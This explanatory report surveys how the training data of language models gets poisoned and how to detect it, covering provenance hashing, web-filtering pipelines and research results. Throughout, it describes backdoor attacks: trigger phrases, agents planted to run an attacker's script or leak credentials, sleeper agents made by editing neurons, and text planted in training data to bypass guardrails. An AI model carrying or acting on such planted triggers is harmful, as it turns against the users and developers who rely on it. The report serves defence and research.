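# Detecting Poisoned Training Data and Stress Testing AI Models Before Release

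## What data poisoning is and where it can be caught

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data to change what an AI model learns. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so anyone who can add or alter them has some influence over that behaviour, even without access to the model. A poisoned example is a document, image or record that an attacker has inserted or altered. The problem dates back at least to the spam filters of the early 2000s. It has become more pressing because developers now train language models on a large part of the public web, which is far more text than any team of people could read.

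### How a model learns, and who can write to its data

A large language model (LLM) is trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model adjusts its internal numbers to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text gathered mostly from the web. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from requests paired with good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to favor the one that people preferred. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

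The training stages use very different amounts of data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built a small version of the whole sequence from open tools. They used 100 billion tokens of web text for pretraining, then about 150,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference pairs and 200 reinforcement-learning tasks, few enough tasks for one careful person to check by hand.

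Fewer people have access to the data in later stages of training. Anyone can add to the pretraining data because, as Anthropic points out, it includes personal websites and blog posts. Fine-tuning data comes from fewer people, but they are not always trusted. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) lists public instruction sets, crowd workers and user interactions among the sources of this data. Preference data depends on the people who compare the answers. A stranger on the web cannot normally reach the post-training data, but a contractor might. The attacker is sometimes the developer. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies a publisher who trains a model, uploads it to a public repository and relies on good benchmark scores to attract users. Such a publisher controls every stage of training, and the users never see the data.

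### Kinds of poisoning, and where they came from

Attackers have different aims. Some want to make the model slightly worse at everything. Some want to cause one specific error, such as misclassifying a single image. Others want to slant the model's output so that it describes a particular company or person negatively. Most current research concerns a fourth aim, which is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The attacker chooses the trigger, which can be a word, phrase, pattern or topic.

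*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A small model answers questions about capital cities and keeps to the right answer even when the user suggests a wrong one. When the phrase "Quartz ledger" comes before the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested, for example that Quito is the capital of Peru. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, is close to 100%. Clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly, stays at about 88%, the same as before the poisoning. A tester who does not know the phrase would have to guess it to trigger the behaviour.

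Poisoned examples also differ in how easy they are to spot. Crude ones carry a wrong label. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. Anyone who opened the file would see a 3 labeled as a 7. Other poisoned examples look correct. In a second experiment, they were lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to answer only in German. No list contained a German word, so reading the examples one at a time would not have exposed them. Yet a model fine-tuned on those lists, mixed with ordinary ones, began answering unrelated questions in German whenever the prompt contained the name Michael.

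Early work on data poisoning focused on email spam filters. These filters learned from messages that users had already sorted, and spammers set out to exploit this. Most of the tricks that researchers presented in 2004 were evasion, which altered a message to get it past a trained filter but left the filter unchanged. Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University, instead interfered with the learning by adding common English words to the spam in the training and test data. The filter started to throw out legitimate mail, and its precision (the share of messages it called spam that really were spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues did comparable damage to support vector machines, a more powerful family of classifiers.

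Attacks like these lower a model's accuracy, which a developer can notice. A backdoored classifier lacks this warning sign because it sorts clean inputs correctly and sends any input with the trigger to the class the attacker picked. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) traces backdoors to two 2017 papers, one by Gu and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues.

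### How little poison is enough

For some years researchers described an attacker's strength as the share of the training data they could poison. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the usual assumption at 5% or lower, and one influential study of pretraining used 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, even 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On that view, large models are fairly safe because nobody can write enough poisoned text.

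Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed as model size increased. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase.

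The researchers measured the attack's effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 held-out passages. Perplexity is high when text is unpredictable, and a rise of 50 already means visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise passed 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack did not work. The result was much the same for the 600-million-parameter model, where the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model, where they made up 0.00016%.

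That number may not hold outside the experiment. The behaviour was about as easy to learn as a backdoor can be, the largest model was small by current standards, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. They also put the documents directly into the training set, whereas a real attacker has to get them past any filter the developer uses. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, argues that the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any chosen text into the training data, rather than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make it longer.

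A year later Hu and colleagues tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive post-training. Their models were agents that write command-line instructions, and the planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a stranger's script. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, about half a million documents, and the backdoor survived even though all of the post-training was clean. One version used a trigger that can turn up in normal work, a file path containing a particular company name. The other used a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. After the last stage of training the rates were as follows.

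| Model size (parameters) | File path: at least 1 of 32 samples | File path: per sample | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 samples | Rare string: per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues' headline figure of 92.7% is the share of triggered requests for which at least one of 32 separate responses from the agent contained the planted command. They counted this way because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is a fair way to describe the danger over a long deployment, but a single response to a triggered request contains the command only about half the time. Without the trigger, the post-trained models never produced the command on 300 ordinary command-line requests, and they produced it in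 at most 0.06% of samples on trigger-free versions of the rare-string tests.

If every request with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance per sample, 32 samples would produce the command at least once on about 44% of requests. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of requests. A tester who knew the right trigger could therefore try it on a handful of requests and still see nothing.

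Hu and colleagues also did five runs with only 250 poisoned documents, covering all three model sizes, and the planted command never appeared after post-training. Although 250 documents can be enough to make a freshly pretrained model produce gibberish, they were not enough to make a finished agent produce a harmful command in these runs.

### Count or share?

Adding clean data can protect a model if an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data, but not if the attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples.

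There is strong evidence that a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Besides the 72 pretrained models, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They raised the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and success still followed the number of poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number and share separately over 161 fine-tuning runs, using a backdoor that made an agent leak credentials. The backdoor never took hold below 750 poisoned examples, even where those 750 made up 49% of the data, but it became common from about 1,000. They found no steady trend when they sorted the runs by share instead.

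In their runs, clean data also helped keep the poisoned behaviour hidden by teaching the model when to behave normally. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model learned the behaviour but often leaked credentials on ordinary requests as well. The rate of these unintended leaks was 2% or less in 31 of the 36 successful runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, but in only 7 of the 27 where they did.

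Clarke and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on 5,000 of the poisoned number lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name Michael. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and vanished when all of it was. They explain this by the contrast between poisoned and clean examples. If every example contains both the task and the trigger, the model can't learn which of the two goes with the odd behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show that it is the trigger. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. The need for contrast may also help explain the fine-tuning result of Souly and colleagues, whose training data always provided it by including one clean refusal of a harmful request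 for every poisoned example.

However, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data can weaken an attack if the defender has enough trusted data. The number of poisoned examples is also not the only factor. Muhamed and colleagues held that number constant, along with the model, the clean data and the trigger, and found success rates from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples carried the poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with the rare string, 50,000 documents gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% at the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents explains that pattern, but each figure comes from a single training run, and the noise is probably large.

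Theory has started to catch up. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study general damage, not backdoors. They write ε for the poisoned share and Δ for the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matched clean model) − 1

In Halder and colleagues' own training runs, the damage Δ roughly follows a power law in the amount of poison ε, Δ ≈ C·ε^a. A smooth textbook model would give a = 2, so halving the poison would quarter the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and training length. To find out why, Halder and colleagues solved a simplified regression problem in which much of the information sits in rare, extreme examples. A number q describes how rare these examples are, and they matter more when q is smaller. In this problem, the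 damage depends on how well the clean data covers each feature the model has to learn.

- Where each feature appears in only a few clean examples, damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)).
- Where every feature has plenty of clean examples, damage grows as ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 2 the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the poison a hundredfold cuts the damage only tenfold where clean examples are scarce, but a hundredfold where they are plentiful. If few clean examples cover a feature, there is little clean data to outweigh a poisoned example, and the share of poison only determines how many features are damaged. Where a feature is well covered, the clean examples dilute the poisoned one.

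Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoor success, and their exact results hold only for the simplified problem, so applying them to backdoors is an extrapolation. It would fit the finding that more clean text barely weakens a backdoor, since a trigger phrase that occurs nowhere in the clean data is about as thinly covered as a feature can be.

Seddik and Seddik do study backdoors, using a model with a single artificial neuron. They ask how much stronger a trigger must be, such as how much more visible a mark on an image, as the poisoned share π shrinks. If the model cannot learn new features, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times stronger. If the model can learn new features, as modern networks do, the strength grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger about three times stronger. The poisoned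 share still matters in this model, but much less than older estimates implied.

Although the theory is unclear, it is fairly clear in practice that defenders should not count on a larger clean corpus to prevent a backdoor. A claim about how much poisoned data an attack needs means little unless it includes the number of poisoned examples, the amount and kind of clean data around them, and the behaviour the attacker wanted.

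### Two ways for a detector to be wrong

A detector looks at items, which may be documents, images or whole models, and flags the suspicious ones. It can miss poison, and it can accuse clean items. Two rates capture this:

true positive rate = poisoned items flagged ÷ all poisoned items

false positive rate = clean items flagged ÷ all clean items

Judging a detector requires both its true positive rate and its false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. Pallakonda and colleagues report both for a monitor that inspects an agent's commands before they run. A small, fast classifier caught every malicious command but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. When a second model read the conversation behind the most suspicious commands, the false positive rate fell to 1.73% and the monitor still caught every malicious command. However, the malicious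 commands were all identical, so the 100% detection rate shows that the monitor catches that one command consistently, but not how well it would catch others.

Because poisoned documents are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. Suppose a corpus holds 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so only one flagged document in roughly 4,400 is poisoned. Deleting everything flagged may be acceptable, because losing 1% of a web corpus does little harm, but having a person read each flagged document is infeasible. The detector also misses 10% of poisoned documents, so if an attacker planted 2,500, 250 would remain. This is why Hu and colleagues say that filters need to catch nearly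 everything.

### Four places to look

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model with methods the attacker may not have foreseen. Defenders can use this advantage in four places.

The first place to catch poisoned data is at its source. A developer can ask where each file came from, who could have edited it, and whether it has changed since someone last checked it. Answering these questions requires provenance, a record of where data came from and what was done to it. This approach works even when the poisoned data looks normal.

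Poison can also be caught in the data itself, before training begins, by filters that search for odd strings, wrong labels or suspicious clusters of similar documents. These filters are poor at detecting poison that reads like ordinary technical prose, as Hu and colleagues' most effective documents did. They also check examples apart from the rest of the training set, so they can miss data that is harmful only in combination. The German number lists, for example, had no effect until they were combined with clean lists.

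A developer can also look for evidence of poisoning in the training run, either by verifying that it used the intended data and procedure or by watching how the model responds to particular examples as it learns. The most obvious signal, the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce), can be useless. In one setting that Pallakonda and colleagues tried, four runs ended with almost identical losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

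The last place to catch poisoning is the finished model, which a defender can search for hidden triggers and stress test before release. Ordinary capability tests are not enough to detect poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, while the clean one averaged 58.3%. Someone who downloads a published model usually has no training data to filter and no record of the training run, so they have to rely on searching the model alone.

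## Checking where training data came from and whether it has changed

One group usually collects a large dataset, another cleans or hosts it, and the model's developer may download it years later. To check this chain without judging the content, the developer can keep a record of each step and use cryptographic hashes to compare the data that arrives with the data someone examined earlier.

### How a hash reveals a change

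A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function computes it from the file's bytes, and its length is fixed, whatever the file's size. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Hash functions are designed so that finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible, so an attacker cannot replace a file without changing its hash.

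Suppose a university publishes a dataset of captioned photographs. Copyright prevents it from distributing the photographs, so it publishes a list of their web addresses and captions, along with a hash of each file taken on the day the university examined it. A year later, a company downloads the photographs and hashes each one. The result might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

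| Caption in the list | Stored hash | Hash a year later | What happened in between | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse at dusk | 7c1e | 7c1e | Nothing | Keep |
| Two dogs on a beach | a904 | 31fb | The site's owner let the domain name lapse, and a stranger bought it and put up another picture | Discard |
| A red tractor | 5d20 | e8b7 | The owner compressed the photograph so that the page would load faster | Discard |

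Without the stored hash, the company would train on the stranger's picture under the caption "Two dogs on a beach". Checking the hash leads the company to discard that picture, but also a harmless one, because a mismatch shows only that a file has changed. The company keeps a file only if H(x′) = H(x), where x is the file that the university examined, x′ is the file that the company received and H is the hash function.

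The list needs protection too, since anyone who can edit it can replace a hash along with the address. The publisher can hash the whole list and sign that hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this list. One signature covers every photograph because the list contains all their hashes.

### Content that changes after someone has vetted it

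Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how exposed real datasets were to this kind of swap, which they call split-view poisoning. In 2022 they checked ten image datasets that maintainers distribute as lists of web addresses, to see which of the listed domains had expired and were for sale. They later added three datasets from 2023. Some of their results are below; the budget figures are lower bounds.

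| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes, before the study |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes, before the study |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the study |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the study |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | Only a looser kind |
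| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | No |

Carlini and colleagues estimate that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Evidence on backdoors suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. When the team simulated an attack on their own copy of the data, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

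Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so by the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total. A publisher therefore needs to hash each file when collecting it, since the file might already have been replaced by release day. People also still download old datasets. The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, returned only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

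Before the study, only PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes, and hardly anyone used them. Neither dataset had an official download tool, and of the six most popular unofficial scripts for each, only one checked the hashes. Carlini and colleagues wrote to every maintainer, and six datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi and LAION-1B-nolang. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests they logged. But Falcon RefinedWeb, MMC4-FF and OBELISC, all released after the paper first appeared, have no hashes.

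Software developers have also stored hashes without checking them. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four major coding agents, which the firm AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Plugin marketplaces tied each plugin to the hash of a reviewed version, but the agents never checked that the code they received matched that hash.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

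A hash does not help if the dataset already contained bad content when someone computed the hash. This can happen with datasets that are periodic copies of a site anyone can edit. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live pages, so developers train on its regular snapshots. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot captures the page before they do, the vandalism stays in that copy.

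Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning, because the snapshots followed a public schedule and a predictable order. They used 18 months of edit records, without editing anything themselves, to estimate that an attacker could have placed bad edits in 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one, and the highest figure was 25.3%. They made cautious assumptions about timing but left out the account bans and rate limits that would surely stop anyone who tried this on thousands of pages. Those measures would be less likely to stop an attacker who targeted only a few hundred pages.

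Both of the defences they propose force a bad edit to survive for longer than moderators need to find it. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that nobody knows when a given page is due. If moderators take time Δ to remove a bad edit and the snapshot takes time L, this protects a share of articles equal to

1 − Δ/L

With their average Δ of 2.5 hours and a snapshot spread over 24 hours, that is about 90%. The more thorough defence is to copy each article, wait, and apply any corrections trusted moderators make during the wait before releasing the snapshot. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Only trusted moderators' changes should count, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

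Rarely visited articles and small language editions are more vulnerable than the averages suggest, because fewer people watch them. A subtle edit may also look fine to everyone who reads it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, though Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. A developer could get some of the same protection alone by comparing consecutive snapshots and dropping text that appears in one but not the next.

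### What a full record contains

A hash lets a developer check whether a file has changed since the hash was computed, but finding out how a bad example got into a training set also requires the data's history. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting advanced AI systems from backdoors, describes what that history should include and how to secure it.

For web data, the developer records the source address and the time of collection. If a domain turns out to have changed hands in March, the collection times let the developer remove only the data gathered from it after the change.

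For synthetic data, which is written by models, the record names the model that generated each example. Banerjee and Aarne consider this critical because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from output unrelated to those traits. The effect depends on both models sharing a base model, so the generator's name shows which examples need the most scrutiny. Storing the generator's instructions would also be sensible, since they would have exposed the German number lists at once.

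The next record to keep is a log of every change made to the data between collection and training, when software strips out page formatting, removes duplicates, filters, and sometimes rewrites or translates the text. Any of these steps could introduce poison. If the log includes the hash of the data before and after each step, an investigator can work backwards to the step where a bad example first appeared. Banerjee and Aarne want similar controls on the filters themselves, because an attacker who weakens a filter doesn't need to disguise the poison. They want filter updates to be logged and jointly approved, and the filters to be tested by inserting records known to be bad.

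A record is of little use if an intruder can rewrite it, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once-read-many storage, which accepts new files but does not allow anyone to alter old ones. A corrected dataset is then stored alongside the earlier version instead of replacing it. They also recommend strict limits on who can change data, copies in separate places and regular re-hashing. The reference hashes should be stored under different access rights, because re-hashing won't reveal a change if the intruder has updated the hashes too.

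Finally, more than one person should have to approve a change to a dataset. This protects against stolen accounts and dishonest employees. Protection against employees matters most in post-training, where outsiders can rarely reach the data. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet post-training data less carefully than web data. They also point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, and an approval rule does not protect against an executive who can waive it alone.

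### Bought datasets and downloaded models

Most developers do not control every source of their data and models. They buy labeled examples from contractors, download datasets from public hubs, and start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained model that someone else has published. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists checkpoints and training datasets among the supply-chain risks of AI agents, along with ordinary software packages. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that a poisoned dataset or checkpoint can lead to a coding agent running an attacker's code on the user's machine. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a downloaded dataset therefore has to check both.

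Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to scrutinize bought data more closely than their own, but they admit that sellers have no settled way to prove their data is sound. They suggest research into custody records that a buyer can audit. In the meantime, a buyer can ask for a hash of every file and a record of how the data was collected, keep a fixed copy of whatever passes inspection, and train only from that copy.

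Checkpoints are easier to hash but harder to inspect. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changes to fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. Banerjee and Aarne had ranked direct tampering with a model's weights (its learned numbers) as a lesser threat, partly because crude tampering causes a visible jump in the model's error. An edit this small might well cause no such jump, but it still changes the file's hash. A user who compares the download's hash with the original publisher's signed hash will notice that someone has altered the model on the way.

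The comparison does not protect users from a malicious publisher. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) note in *Kerkoporta*, a study by Northeastern University and Microsoft, that no established procedure can certify a downloaded checkpoint as free of backdoors. Good test scores do not rule out poisoning either. One of their poisoned models scored 57.8% on a benchmark of command-line tasks, compared with 51.3% for the clean original, not counting runs that timed out. Syros and colleagues recommend paying attention to a model's provenance, screening its behaviour in the same agent software the user intends to run, and tightly limiting what the agent may do. A user who cannot find out who trained a checkpoint, and on what data, has good reason to choose another one.

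### What the checks miss and what they cost

Data with a matching hash is unchanged but may still be harmful. Banerjee and Aarne recount how in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get around the model's safety guardrails. Since the text was malicious from the start, a hash would only have confirmed that it had reached the training set intact.

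Signatures have a similar limit. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers hijacked a software project's publishing credentials in June 2026 and released malicious versions of 32 packages with supply-chain integrity signatures. The signatures showed that the packages came from the project's own publishing system, which the attackers had taken over. A dishonest or compromised publisher could also sign different dataset lists for different customers. Carlini and colleagues propose public logs of these lists, modeled on the logs that browsers use to catch fraudulent website certificates, so that customers can confirm they all received the same list.

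Most of the web has no signatures. A general crawl such as Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderator to reverse bad changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, which makes an attack harder but would also discard anything original. For web text, provenance is therefore mostly useful once a developer has found one bad page and wants to trace everything related to it.

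The largest measured drawback of strict hashing is lost data. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, presumably for harmless reasons in nearly every case. If so, the check has a false positive rate of about 62%. Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M uses, stay the same when someone resizes or compresses an image, so they would save most of this data. But they are not a safe replacement, because an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

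It is better to treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate. When Carlini and colleagues searched CC3M for a real attack, they looked for domains where the images had changed and the registration records suggested a new owner. Three domains with more than ten images met both conditions. One belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements, and the other two had not actually changed owners. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M either. A developer could use the same test to keep most of the changed images and examine only the few suspicious domains by hand. This would miss an attacker who broke into a site without buying it, or one who spread poisoned images across many domains with only a few images on each.

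Hashes of a training dataset take up far less storage than a complete history of a model's weights. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for the five billion images in LAION-5B would fill about 160 gigabytes, compared with several hundred terabytes for the images themselves. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally like a snapshot of the model at every training step, because the weights change constantly and no fixed reference hash exists until training ends. For a 13-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, 100,000 steps would take up 2.6 petabytes for the weights alone. Banerjee and Aarne concede that this is impractical for now and call for research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly.

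They also accept that companies avoid these measures because they slow people down. But the slowest measures do not have to cover everything. Two people cannot approve every page of a web crawl, but they can approve the script that collects it and personally review changes to the much smaller post-training sets, where an insider is the most likely attacker.

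## Filtering data before any model is trained on it

A file can come from a known source, match its hash and still contain poison, so a developer also has to examine the content. For web text, this begins with curation, the automatic cleaning that turns crawled pages into training text. Curation is meant to remove junk, but it also removes some poison. Developers can add filters that check for signs of poison, such as improbable text, wrong labels or false claims. Curation and these filters run before training, so they cannot use the activations or gradients of a model trained on the suspect data.

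### How a web page becomes training text

A page from a travel blog might contain a menu, an article about a hike, some advertisements and a dozen reader comments. A crawler saves the page's code, and a typical pipeline then processes it in five steps.

1. Text extraction pulls out the readable text and tries to leave behind menus, buttons and other page furniture.
2. Rule-based filters discard pages with simple faults, such as a web address on a blocklist, very little text, too many symbols or the same lines over and over.
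3. A language filter estimates how likely the page is to be in English, or whichever language the developer wants, and discards pages with a low score.
4. A quality classifier, a small model trained on examples of good and bad text, scores the page. The pipeline keeps it if the score is above a threshold.
5. Duplicate removal looks for pages that match or nearly match. One common method splits each page into short overlapping word sequences and divides the number of sequences that two pages share by the number that appear in either. If the result is close to 1, the pipeline keeps only one of the pages.

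Filtering removes most of a web crawl before training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes a pipeline that cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion. Rule-based steps removed 76% of the original pool, and the English filter removed another 2.5%. In *Dolma* (2024), an earlier open corpus, the language filter removed 62% of the web pages by size. The language filters' shares differ partly because a filter can only remove what earlier steps have left. The *Olmo 3* report recommends running the language filter last because it is slow, and by then the rules have presumably discarded most pages in other languages.

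### How much inserted text survives

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that a stranger adds to a web page would get through such a pipeline. Their method, which they published in July 2026 and call HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the text has passed the step before:

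P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(extraction keeps it) × P(filters keep the page)

They applied it to reader comments. They posted nothing on real sites, to avoid harming them. They scanned 181,857 pages from the public web archive Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. They replaced the comments in their saved copies with short question-and-answer texts, then ran the pages through the tools that produced Olmo 3's training data. The last column below applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

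| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |
| Duplicate removal | No effect | 1,300 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them, and the whole chain let through about 0.13%. The rule-based filters removed the most, about 71% of the pages they checked. Duplicate removal probably did nothing because it compared whole pages, which were otherwise different. *Dolma* also removed repeated paragraphs, which might catch a comment posted on many sites.

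The filters seem to have removed pages for reasons other than the poison. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages survived filtering, and they do not consider the difference from 5.5% significant.

The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which have no comments. Among pages that do have comments, about 3.9% reached the training data with the inserted text. However, in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment software, only 23% allowed posting without an account. If an attacker can post only on those pages, the overall figure falls to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would reduce it further, and companies with their own crawlers and filters may get quite different results, so the estimate is best treated as an order of magnitude.

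Graf and colleagues also tried the method on online advertisements, which let outsiders put content on many sites at once. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the crawled pages, because the content loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Even when they ran the scripts on 10,000 pages, no advertiser's words ended up in the extracted text. Developers can therefore worry less about advertisements than about comments.

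Text that reaches the training data does not necessarily change the finished model. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from comments favoring one company over a rival. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favored company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data nearly closed the gap, leaving the rates at 54.0% and 51.3%.

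They suggest that pipelines either remove comments before extraction or filter them more strictly than the main text. This would take little effort and would block the route they measured.

### Rewriting the text with a model

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives the rewriting. They took pages that had already passed the filters, inserted four kinds of poison, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

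| Inserted poison | What they looked for afterwards | Survived in |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% of documents |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Fluent claims that one company is better | The claim | 65.3% |

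Rewriting is a promising defence against backdoors that depend on an exact string, since it usually removed the trigger even when the harmful content remained. It is a weak defence against false claims in ordinary prose, because a good paraphrase preserves their meaning. It also turns web text into synthetic data, so the developer has to trust the model that does the rewriting.

### Text that looks right but is wrong

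The pipeline steps above check a document's form but not whether its content is true. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences using tools that opponents of AI already run on the web. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves AI crawlers code and prose that contain deliberate errors. The researchers collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026, audited a sample by hand, and found broken logic, misused functions or other defects in 66.5% of the code documents.

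Even so, 93.6% of the code passed the public pipeline used to build the StarCoder2 code dataset, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Of the audited documents that passed, 65.2% were defective, nearly the same proportion as before filtering. The results for prose depended on which of three public pipelines the researchers used.

| Share that survives | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
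| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Raw web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

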